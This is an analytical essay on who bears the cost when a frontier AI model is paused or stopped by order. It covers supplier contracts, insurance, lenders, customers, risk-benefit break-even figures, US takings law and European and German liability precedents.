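| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | If Microsoft breaches the contract and doesn't fix it, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
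| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google, it must pay the difference, and CNA reports similar terms for Amazon. A six-week dip might not cause a shortfall if Anthropic can make up the use later. That depends on how often the supplier compares spending with the minimum. A long stop probably would cause one, and Anthropic would then pay for computing it couldn't use. Part of that money would go to Google, which could train a competing model in the meantime.

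Even canceling the SpaceXAI contract would save Anthropic little in a short pause, because at full delivery it will owe about $3.1 billion a month, or around $9.3 billion over the notice period. A developer that canceled during a pause might also struggle to find as many chips afterward. SpaceXAI can give notice too. Either party could end the original agreement of May 2026 on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

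Many commercial contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control keeps it from doing what it promised. Under general contract law, such a clause would probably help a developer more with its customers than with its suppliers. A stop order can prevent the developer from providing a model but not from paying rent on its chips, and many clauses expressly exclude payments. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court held that these clauses ordinarily cover only the events they name, so a developer would want its contracts to mention government orders.

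A contract would rarely excuse a developer for missing its obligations during a self-imposed pause, because the developer chose to stop. It might not excuse a developer that was ordered to pause either, if the developer's own weak safeguards led to the order. Where a contract does excuse a party that is obeying an order, the developer has a reason to wait for one instead of stopping on its own.

Business-interruption insurance has a similar gap. It replaces lost income and covers continuing expenses, but standard US policies require physical loss or damage to property. When governments closed restaurants during the COVID-19 pandemic, most US courts rejected the owners' claims because their buildings were undamaged. A data center idled by a stop order would also be undamaged, so a standard policy would probably not cover its losses. In *FCA v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court largely sided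 with policyholders, but many of those policies specifically covered closures caused by disease.

A developer would therefore probably need a policy that explicitly covers stop orders. If the chance of a six-week stop were 5 percent a year and the insured loss were $350 million, an insurer would have to charge at least $17.5 million a year to cover expected claims. It would also have very few cases from which to estimate that probability.

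### Lenders and shareholders

A $350 million loss would hardly threaten a company that had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, according to Hindustan Times. A pause that lasted many months or took a major model off the market would be a greater risk to lenders.

A supplier partly protects some lenders. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic can't pay, Broadcom makes up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion.

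The chips might sell for much less during an industry-wide pause, because other developers would need fewer of them. If the pause affected only Anthropic, there would be more potential buyers. But an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warns that the chips in this deal, Google's TPUs, are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School says that supplier guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

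A pause could also suddenly raise Anthropic's borrowing costs. Under a separate deal, the company may cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent if Anthropic doesn't meet certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the extra four points would cost $1.68 billion a year, almost five times the loss from idle computing in the example. The holder could then also convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, so $85 of debt would buy $100 of stock at the expense of existing shareholders.

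Shareholders are paid last, after staff, suppliers and lenders. The cloud analyst David Linthicum argued in Fortune (2026) after the June directive that anyone betting on AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. If investors did, they probably paid less for their shares because of that risk.

### Customers

Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend at least $10 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Many pay for each unit of text the model reads or writes, so Anthropic loses that revenue as soon as the model is off. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so they may keep paying unless their terms give them a refund.

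Disrupted work can cost a customer more than the subscription. During the June shutdown, The National Law Review advised companies to find every tool that used the suspended models, including automated ones, and to disable it or send its requests elsewhere. It also advised them to check, before switching to another model, whether their own policies, customer contracts or industry rules required a new review. If 12,000 customers each spent 40 hours on this at $100 an hour, it would cost them $48 million in total. Software contracts commonly exclude claims for a customer's lost profits, so customers would probably bear most of these costs.

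TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that companies keep a backup system that can switch to another model immediately. This would work well if an order covered one developer, but less well if several had to stop together. Companies would also have to pay for the backup in years when no developer was ordered to stop.

### What share prices can't show

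Investors got two chances in 2026 to react to news of slower AI development, and they reacted in opposite ways.

Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent and its rival AMD 4 percent on Monday, September 14, after Amodei's first essay and the endorsements from other AI leaders, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Mint's *Japanese stocks* reports that the technology investor SoftBank lost 10.7 percent in Tokyo.

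Other news moved prices that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, and investors were waiting for a Federal Reserve interest-rate decision, according to Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). Altman had ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026).

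Even without these complications, the fall would not measure the cost of a pause. Nobody had ordered one, and the leaders were proposing a slower pace with no fixed end. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the losses appeared mainly in the shares of chipmakers and other suppliers. If a developer spends $1 billion less on chips, Nvidia loses the sale but the developer keeps the money. Max Kettner of the bank HSBC thought a slower buildout could eventually make AI companies more profitable.

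Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on November 30, the day it announced its six-week delay, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) puts the increase in market value at about $190 billion, which would be a gain from the delay only if the delay caused the rise.

There are better explanations for the rise in Anthropic's stock. MSCI added the company to its global indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy shares. An analyst also published a strong estimate of Anthropic's sales. AI stocks in general were recovering, and Anthropic had fallen 26.5 percent in its first four days of trading, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026).

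Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement with an event study, which compares a share's movement with the movement they would have expected given the rest of the market. This requires a record of how the share normally moves and a day without other important news. November 30 was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading, so there was little record to use. And a $350 million loss would be about 0.025 percent of the company's market value, or less than 3 cents a share, which is too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's price movement.

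### Weighing the cost against the danger

A pause breaks even when its cost equals the harm it prevents on average:

required cut in the chance of harm = cost of the pause / size of the harm

To break even, a pause that costs $350 million has to cut the chance of a $1 billion harm by 35 percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.35 points. If the developer also loses sales for good and the cost rises to $860 million, the required cuts are 86 points and 0.86 points.

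The smaller harm is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage. In the earlier example of a test for rare dangers, a model that failed once had a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, so even a pause that removed all of that danger would fall slightly short of the 35-point reduction needed to justify it. The bill's other threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing 50 would be worth $650 million, and a $350 million pause would have to cut the chance of harm by 54 points. A costly pause therefore needs strong evidence when the potential harm is near the bill's minimums. For a catastrophe a hundred times as large, quite weak evidence is enough if the pause removes the danger rather than postponing it.

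The $350 million leaves out most of what the public might lose. The public could bear some of the developer's loss through taxes, because a US company that pays the 21 percent federal corporate tax could deduct the wasted computing and pay up to $74 million less. Delaying AI's benefits could cost the public far more. Suppose that AI adds one percentage point a year to the growth of a $30 trillion economy. An industry-wide pause that set this back by six weeks would lower output by about $35 billion a year until the economy caught up. If catching up took a year, the pause would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion harm by 35 percentage points to make up for the lost output, a hundred times the cut needed for the developer's loss alone. A stop order against one developer would cost the public much less, because customers could use other models and rivals would continue their research.

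### When the stakes are everyone's lives

For the most powerful AI, the possible benefits and harms are too large for this kind of accounting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means he counts only what happens to people who already exist. They will all die eventually, but superintelligence might find cures for disease and aging.

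In Bostrom's simplest model, developing superintelligence raises people's life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 percent. The model assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would live about 1,400 years if superintelligence went well, so a 3 percent chance of success gives an expected 42 years. Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His fuller models allow for progress in safety and for people caring less about additional years when they already expect many, but accepting a high risk is still often the better choice in them.

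Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If the model is already trained, a pause after a dangerous finding would come at roughly the point where he sees value in waiting.

Even on his view, a short delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. A six-week delay would therefore deprive at most about 0.09 percent of existing people of their chance at a much longer life. If it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points, it would save more people than that.

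The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and someone who cares about them would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out this perspective and other important factors, as Bostrom acknowledges at the start of the online version. Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

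The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for faster growth. In one of his examples, AI has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year, or about a one in three chance over 40 years. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, quotes him as saying that people with "log preferences" would take that gamble for a 50-fold increase in consumption. With such preferences, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being.

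In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones finds that the amount of AI risk people would accept depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses value to them as they get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log preferences. At 2 or more, consumption can provide only a limited amount of well-being, and people become much more cautious.

An example shows why. Suppose that people value a year of life at six times their current annual consumption, so their well-being is 6 units. With log preferences, a 50-fold increase in consumption raises it to about 9.9 units, and they would accept up to a 39 percent chance of extinction to get it, because 1 − 6/9.9 ≈ 0.39. With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited consumption could raise well-being only to 7 units, so they would accept at most 14 percent. The technology is the same in both cases. Bostrom's figure is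 much higher mainly because he counts extra years of life, which lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, which extends Jones's model to pauses, shows how a coding error can change such answers. In August 2025 its author reported that the code for calculating the best length for a pause had stopped at the best option nearby instead of searching all of them. With the error fixed, some pause was optimal in cases the original code had missed.

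## When the state must pay for stopping a lawful business

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model without paying for the delay. A developer seeking compensation would have to rely on the Constitution or general laws about suing the government. No court appears to have decided such a claim over a stopped AI model, so the best guides are cases in which officials closed other lawful businesses, including gyms, gold mines and nuclear reactors.

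### What counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court explained in 1960 that the rule exists to stop the government from forcing a few people to bear costs that the public as a whole should bear.

The government almost always has to pay when it seizes property or lets someone else occupy it, but usually not when it only restricts what owners may do. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government took over a coal mine to prevent a strike and had to pay the owner for some of the losses. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), it closed gold mines for almost three years during the Second World War to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. It owed nothing because it never took possession of the mines. A stop order is much more like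 the gold mine case, since officials would turn the model off but wouldn't use it themselves.

A restriction can still go so far that it becomes a regulatory taking. The owner wins almost automatically if the restriction removes all economically beneficial use of the property. That rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which a new law banned building on two beachfront lots that the owner had bought for $975,000. In other cases, judges weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

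- how much value the owner loses
- how far the restriction upsets the reasonable expectations behind the investment
- the character of the government's action

In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) calls the meaning of the third factor "often mysterious". Owners seldom win under this test. A legal fellow at the Pacific Legal Foundation surveyed more than 200 state court cases on regulatory takings and found that owners almost always lost, according to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication for landlords.

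### Temporary stops

The leading case on temporary restrictions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had banned nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to keep the lake clear. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land for that period.

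The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The majority refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, because every delay would then be a total loss for as long as it lasted. It reasoned that the land would recover its value once the ban ended. It also worried that officials who had to pay for every delay would rush their decisions.

The state may still have to pay for a temporary stop. Owners can argue that the Penn Central factors favor them, an argument the Tahoe owners chose not to make on appeal. The Court accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", and it didn't decide whether a series of short moratoria could add up to a taking. In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist included later restrictions and put the length of the ban at almost six years. He argued that the government would have had to pay if it had leased the land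 for that long.

Courts have applied the same reasoning to businesses closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan kept gyms shut for about six months in 2020, and one gym sued for compensation without disputing that the closure was prudent. The trial judge let the case continue, partly because the state offered no evidence explaining why casinos could reopen before gyms. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *The Gym 24/7 Fitness LLC v. State of Michigan* (2022) and ordered judgment for the state.

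The appeals judges thought the property had kept some value and had probably regained the rest when the gym reopened, according to Insurance Journal's *Michigan Court* (2024). Michigan's highest court let the ruling stand, 5–2. The gym then asked the US Supreme Court to reconsider both Penn Central and Tahoe-Sierra, but the Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan*. The refusal sets no precedent and leaves the existing rules in place.

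Land is more likely than an AI model to regain its value when a ban ends. Owners around Lake Tahoe waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so a 32-month building ban did them little harm. A frontier model could be obsolete after 32 months.

### Preventing harm without paying

The government can also cite older cases in which the Supreme Court let it restrict or destroy property without paying for the loss. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered owners to cut down red cedar trees that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards. The owners could keep the wood, but they got nothing for the loss of the living trees. The Court held that the state could sacrifice the cedars to save the more valuable orchards. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles had banned brickmaking in part of the city. A brickyard owner said the ban cut the value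 of his land from $800,000 to $60,000, but the Court upheld it.

Lucas limited this defense. If a rule destroys all the value of a piece of land, the state must pay unless it shows that existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the land's use. It isn't enough for the legislature to call that use harmful.

Whether the state must pay for a false alarm is harder to predict. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most claims for compensation from the US government, reached different results in two farm cases. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a quarantine against bird flu prevented turkey breeders from selling eggs to their usual customers, though their birds were healthy. They sold the flock for slaughter, and the court upheld an award of compensation. In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), regulators had restricted egg sales from farms linked to salmonella outbreaks.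 The company could still sell the eggs for pasteurizing at a lower price, and the court denied compensation, partly because the rules protected public health.

A developer whose model proved harmless would rely on the turkey case, and the government on the egg case, especially if its order let the developer keep using the model for research.

Musser notes that the government may not have to pay when it takes property in an emergency. But in *TrinCo Investment v. United States* (2013), a case about private timber the Forest Service burned while fighting wildfires, the Federal Circuit required an actual emergency. If officials stopped a model because of a test that later turned out to be wrong, a court would have to decide whether their reasonable fear was enough to excuse the government from paying.

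### Are model weights property?

Takings law protects only property, and the Supreme Court has said that the activity of making a profit isn't property in itself. A developer would therefore have to base its claim on something it owns. That would probably be the model's weights, because the developer can use any chips it owns for other work while the model is off.

Musser explains that copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. Patents cover only some AI inventions. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information as long as its owner keeps it secret.

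In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides, which officials could use when considering competitors' products. The company could claim compensation only for data it had submitted while the law promised secrecy, because it had no reasonable expectation of secrecy at other times.

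A stop order wouldn't reveal the weights, so the developer would keep its secret. It would have a much better claim to compensation if the state ordered it to publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public. Musser reports that xAI has made a similar argument against a California law requiring developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general descriptions threatened any secret, and xAI has appealed.

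The Supreme Court has also protected other property less than land. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), it allowed a ban on selling eagle feathers because owners could still keep and display them. In *Lucas*, it added that owners of movable goods should expect new rules that might make the goods commercially worthless. A developer under a stop is somewhat like the feather owners, since it may still keep and study its weights.

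### Ninety days or two years

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion, all of it from profit it will earn evenly over the next 18 months. The developer's other models, code and data are worth another $40 billion. If sales lost during a stop never come back, a 90-day stop costs the developer about 3/18 of the $10 billion, or $1.7 billion, and a two-year stop costs all of it.

| Test | 90-day stop | Stop renewed for two years |
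|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's value lost | 17 percent | 100 percent |
| Share of all $50 billion lost | 3 percent | 20 percent |
| Total loss of use (Lucas) | Fails | Succeeds only if a judge considers the model alone and applies the rule beyond land |
| Length (Tahoe-Sierra) | Short | Long enough for "special skepticism" |
| Expectations (Penn Central) | Weak claim if the stop law predates the model | Better claim if officials had suggested a short stop |
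| Harm prevention (Miller) | Strong defense if the danger is real | Weaker defense if tests remain inconclusive |

The developer would want a judge to compare its loss with the value of the paused model alone, while the government would want the comparison to include all the developer's related assets. The Supreme Court's instruction to look at the property "as a whole" favors the government, but nobody knows what counts as a single AI asset.

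A developer's expectations may depend on when it invested. Its claim is stronger if it trained the model before Congress passed the stop law, though timing alone doesn't decide the case. A developer that had published a policy of stopping when a model became too dangerous would struggle to argue that a stop was unexpected.

The third Penn Central factor, the character of the government's action, could help the developer a little. The Tahoe-Sierra majority thought a general moratorium was less likely to single out individual owners unfairly, whereas a stop order names one company. The government would reply that it chose that company because its model was found to have a dangerous capability.

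Under the FRONTIER Act, a two-year stop would require a 45-day provisional order, a 90-day final order and seven 90-day renewals, for a total of 765 days. A judge might consider each order separately or treat them as one long stop, a question about repeated moratoria that the Court left open in 2002. A developer would also have to ask officials for relief before claiming a taking. It could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer under the bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The office's summary omits this deadline.

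A developer would almost certainly lose a claim for compensation over a lawful 90-day pause. It would have a real chance if the pause lasted two years, particularly if officials never confirmed the danger, but it would probably still lose. Even if it won, compensation normally covers only the market value of what the government took, so the developer might recover nothing for idle chips or lost customers.

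### When the order was unlawful

A court can set aside an unlawful order, but that doesn't compensate the developer for the days the model was off. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States unless it "unequivocally consents". The Federal Circuit repeated this rule in *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (2026). The general law that lets judges set aside federal orders excludes money damages, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide them either.

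The Federal Tort Claims Act allows lawsuits over negligence by federal employees, but its discretionary-function exception bars claims over decisions that involve judgment and public policy, even if the official abused that discretion. Deciding whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk is that kind of decision.

The exception doesn't protect an official who ignores a mandatory step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without receiving required test data. A developer might similarly argue that the Secretary skipped a required technical assessment. The developer would still have to show that state law would hold a private person liable for comparable conduct. The Act also excludes claims for interference with contracts.

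Congress can pass a special law to help the victims of a government mistake. It did so for a family of spinach growers after the Food and Drug Administration wrongly reported pesticide on their crop in the 1960s. An AI developer would have better lobbyists than the growers did, but it still can't count on Congress to pass such a law.

A recent case offers another route to compensation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned most evictions for unpaid rent from September 2020 to August 2021. After the Supreme Court indicated that the CDC had exceeded its powers, the government argued that it couldn't owe landlords compensation for an unauthorized order. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument 2–1 in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). It held that an unlawful order can still support a takings claim if officials issued it in good faith as part of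 their normal duties. It also let the landlords argue that the ban was a physical taking, because they couldn't remove tenants who didn't pay.

*DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) reports that the full court refused to rehear the case and that the government missed its deadline to go to the Supreme Court. The dissenting judge had warned that total liability could exceed $50 billion. Multifamily Dive reported in 2026 that the two sides were discussing a settlement. A lawyer for the landlords expected it to total about $1 billion for roughly 1,800 claimants, an average of around $560,000 each, but the two sides had not agreed on a formula.

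The law is still unsettled. A concurring opinion in the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. US* (2025) accepted that "authorized" has two reasonable meanings and called for guidance from the Supreme Court. *Darby* could help an AI developer show that the government was responsible for a mistaken stop order, but the developer would still have to prove a taking. Unlike the eviction moratorium in *Darby*, a stop order doesn't force a business to house anyone against its will.

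According to the passage of Darby quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, an act that violates an explicit prohibition is probably unauthorized, so it can't support a takings claim. This could produce an odd result under the FRONTIER Act, which would prohibit officials from using other powers to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might face a claim if a Secretary made an honest mistake under Section 8, but not if the Secretary ignored that prohibition. In the second case, the developer would have to get an injunction quickly to limit its loss.

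### European property and liability law

European courts distinguish between depriving owners of property and controlling how they use it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must normally compensate owners it deprives of property. When it only controls use, it must strike a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's, which it can often do without paying. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar distinction.

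The state can sometimes even order the destruction of property without compensating the owner. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), officials had ordered Scottish fish farms to destroy stock because of disease, and the EU Court of Justice held that the right to property didn't require compensation. Withdrawing a model from sale is less drastic, since the developer keeps the model.

If the European Commission unlawfully used its powers under the AI Act, the developer could seek damages from the EU. It would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, an actual loss, and a direct link between the two. Where the Commission has broad discretion, a breach is serious enough only if the Commission "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits of its power.

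The Court set out this test in *Bergaderm* (2000). The Commission had restricted an ingredient in a company's sun oil because of concerns about cancer, and the company had gone into liquidation. The Court rejected the claim for damages.

A company that proves a serious breach may not recover much money either. Schneider Electric claimed about €1.7 billion after the Commission blocked its merger with Legrand without giving it a proper chance to answer one of the Commission's objections. In 2009 the Court of Justice limited Schneider's compensation to the costs of taking part in a renewed merger review.

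The EU is even less likely to pay for a lawful act. In *FIAMM* (2008), the Court found no general rule making the EU liable for lawful legislation, even if a few companies suffer unusually large losses. A developer could argue that an order against a single model is different from legislation, but would have little precedent to rely on.

National law determines whether national authorities are liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a hotel and restaurant owner in Brandenburg had no right to compensation for a pandemic closure. The court left it to lawmakers to decide how much aid businesses should get.

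### Germany's nuclear shutdowns

Germany also provides a close precedent for an unlawful emergency stop. On March 14, 2011, three days after the Fukushima disaster began, the federal government announced a three-month shutdown of the country's seven oldest reactors and an eighth plant, Krümmel. State governments issued the orders. The energy company RWE shut down its Biblis plant in Hesse as ordered but sued in April, arguing that the plant met all safety requirements.

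A court in Hesse found the Biblis closure order illegal because RWE hadn't had enough opportunity to respond, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. Germany's highest administrative court upheld that decision, as Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules* reports.

The companies had to seek damages in separate cases. For the three-month stop, RWE claimed €235 million, E.ON €380 million and EnBW €260 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out*. DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016) reports that EnBW lost in April 2016 because it hadn't immediately sought a court order against the shutdown. E.ON lost too, and DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* notes that RWE, by contrast, had sued early.

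A developer that cooperated with a German stop order to stay on good terms with officials could lose its claim in the same way. Applying this rule to a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would be unfair, because the bill generally prevents developers from challenging such orders in court.

RWE had sued early but still struggled to prove its losses. The consultancy NERA, which Hesse hired to challenge RWE's figures, argued that the shutdown had raised electricity prices and therefore the profits of RWE's other plants. RWE had also saved on a fuel tax. The court in Essen agreed that higher earnings elsewhere should be offset against RWE's losses, and proposed a settlement much closer to Hesse's figure than to RWE's. In December 2016 the operators announced they would drop their lawsuits over the three-month shutdown as part of a deal that also covered nuclear waste. None of the three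 operators had won a final award of damages, even though the courts had found the Biblis order illegal.

An AI developer would face similar deductions. Revenue from customers who switched to one of its older models would reduce its claim, and so would other uses of its chips.

The permanent phase-out cost Germany much more than the temporary stop. In the summer of 2011, parliament closed the eight plants for good and required the rest to shut by 2022. Before the Constitutional Court ruled, Clean Energy Wire estimated that the operators could claim more than €15 billion if the court fully agreed with them.

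In December 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law that sped up the country's nuclear phase-out. It held that the state hadn't expropriated the plants, because it hadn't acquired them. But in 2002 parliament had promised the operators fixed amounts of electricity production, and in 2010 it had extended the plants' lives. The court required a remedy for some of the production the operators could no longer use, and for investments they had made relying on the extension.

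After another ruling in 2020 found parliament's first attempt at compensation inadequate, the government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The total was about 16 percent of €15 billion.

The operators got this money mainly because the state broke earlier promises. An AI developer might have a similar claim if officials approved its two-year training project, it spent $1 billion relying on that approval, and the officials then changed the policy without new evidence of danger. A developer with no such assurance would have a much weaker case.

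### Claims by foreign funders

Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, also claimed almost €4.7 billion from Germany before an international tribunal under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. The 2021 settlement ended that case before the tribunal decided whether Germany had to pay.

Other investment treaties cover a wider range of businesses and may let foreign shareholders sue even if the company they invested in can't. These treaties generally require states to pay for expropriation and to treat investors fairly. But tribunals often accept that a state doesn't have to pay for good-faith regulation that protects the public without discriminating. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), a tribunal rejected a tobacco company's claim over cigarette packaging rules and ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs. An investor in AI would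 have a better chance of winning if officials had broken a specific promise or used safety as an excuse to punish a foreign owner.

Some of the biggest foreign funders of American AI are not covered by a suitable treaty. SoftBank, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, is Japanese, and neither Japan nor the United Arab Emirates has an agreement with the United States that allows such claims. Singapore has one, but it contains an essential security exception that the US government could invoke. Within the EU, a 2018 Court of Justice ruling largely bars one member country's investors from using these tribunals against another member country.

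### How much stays with the developer

If the law is silent, the likely division of losses looks like this:

| System | Lawful 90-day stop | Lawful two-year stop | Unlawful stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer bears nearly all | Developer bears most; a takings claim is possible | Developer bears nearly all unless it proves a taking |
| European Commission | Developer bears nearly all | Developer bears nearly all | Developer bears most unless the breach was serious |
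| Germany | Developer bears nearly all | Developer bears most; broken promises may require payment | Developer may recover part if it sues at once |
| Investment treaties | Investors bear nearly all | Investors bear most | Investors may recover part if a treaty applies |

For a rough estimate in the American case, suppose the developer has a 5 percent chance of winning after a lawful 90-day stop and would recover half of its $1.7 billion loss. Its claim is worth about $43 million before legal fees, so on average it bears 97.5 percent of the loss. If its chance rises to 25 percent after two years, it bears 87.5 percent. These chances are guesses, but even a fairly hopeful developer would have to plan to pay for most of a pause itself.

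A paused developer would also have to stay in business until any payment arrived. The American landlords were still negotiating more than five years after the eviction ban began, and the German operators waited ten years for their settlement.

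## How compensation affects testing and reporting

A developer that expects to pay for nearly all of a pause has a financial reason not to find out whether its model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A thorough test costs $5 million and would reveal the capability if it exists, leading to a pause that costs $350 million, the figure for idle computing in the earlier six-week example. If the developer runs the test, its expected cost is $5 million + 0.30 × $350 million = $110 million. If it skips the test, and a dangerous capability would come to light some other way only 30 percent of the time, its expected cost is 0.30 × 0.30 × $350 million = $31.5 million.

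A developer could also run a weak test instead of no test. Even a developer that believes its model is safe has reason to fear a good test, because many alarms are false.

Compensation reduces the money a developer loses by finding and reporting a dangerous capability, but it also creates moral hazard. If the government repays the whole loss from a pause, the developer saves nothing by preventing one, so it has less reason to spend money on precautions.

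### What investors should expect

Most of the economics of compensation concerns land and livestock, and none of the work below is about AI. In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the legal scholar Michelman compared paying people who lose from a government measure with refusing to pay them. Refusing upsets the losers and their sympathizers, and other people invest less because they fear the same treatment. Michelman called these effects "demoralization costs". "Settlement costs" are the time and money needed to settle the claim and any others that officials can't easily distinguish from it. On a purely utilitarian view, the government should pay if demoralization costs are higher than settlement costs, but drop the measure if both are higher than its net benefit.

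For example, a pause might have a net benefit of $650 million. Settling the developer's claim would cost $20 million in staff and legal fees, while refusing it would cost $50 million in resentment and lost investment, so the government should pay. Neither figure includes the compensation itself, because it only moves money from taxpayers to the developer. But if this payment led hundreds of other businesses to claim compensation for safety closures, settling might cost $200 million, and the government should refuse.

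Michelman suggested that people cope better with accidents than with losses that a majority deliberately imposes on them. A claim to compensation is therefore stronger when the loss is large, easy to measure and confined to a few people, or when the policy's benefit is doubtful. It is weaker when many people share the burden, or when the losers had enough political influence to get something in return. By these standards, a developer stopped after an inconclusive test has a fairly good claim, although its lobbying power counts against it. A developer has a much weaker claim if every developer must wait. Michelman's final test was fairness rather than efficiency, and he thought legislatures and agencies had left too much of the question to the courts.

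Full compensation can encourage investors to put too much money into projects that the government may stop. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, found that when the decision to take land doesn't depend on how the owner uses it, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is not. Similarly, suppose an AI developer can spend $100 million on a feature that will earn $150 million, or nothing if an authority stops the model. If the chance of a stop is 40 percent, the feature earns $90 million on average, so it isn't worth building. With full compensation, the developer receives $150 million either way, so it builds the feature.

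In practice, a developer's choices affect its chance of being stopped, for example when it trains a model to find flaws in software. Blume and colleagues found that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient in such cases. In *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, Miceli (2007) disputes their account and finds that the compensation rule doesn't affect how much landowners invest. But the landowners in his model also decide how much land the government may acquire. AI developers don't decide how many pauses the public will pay for, so his result may not apply to them.

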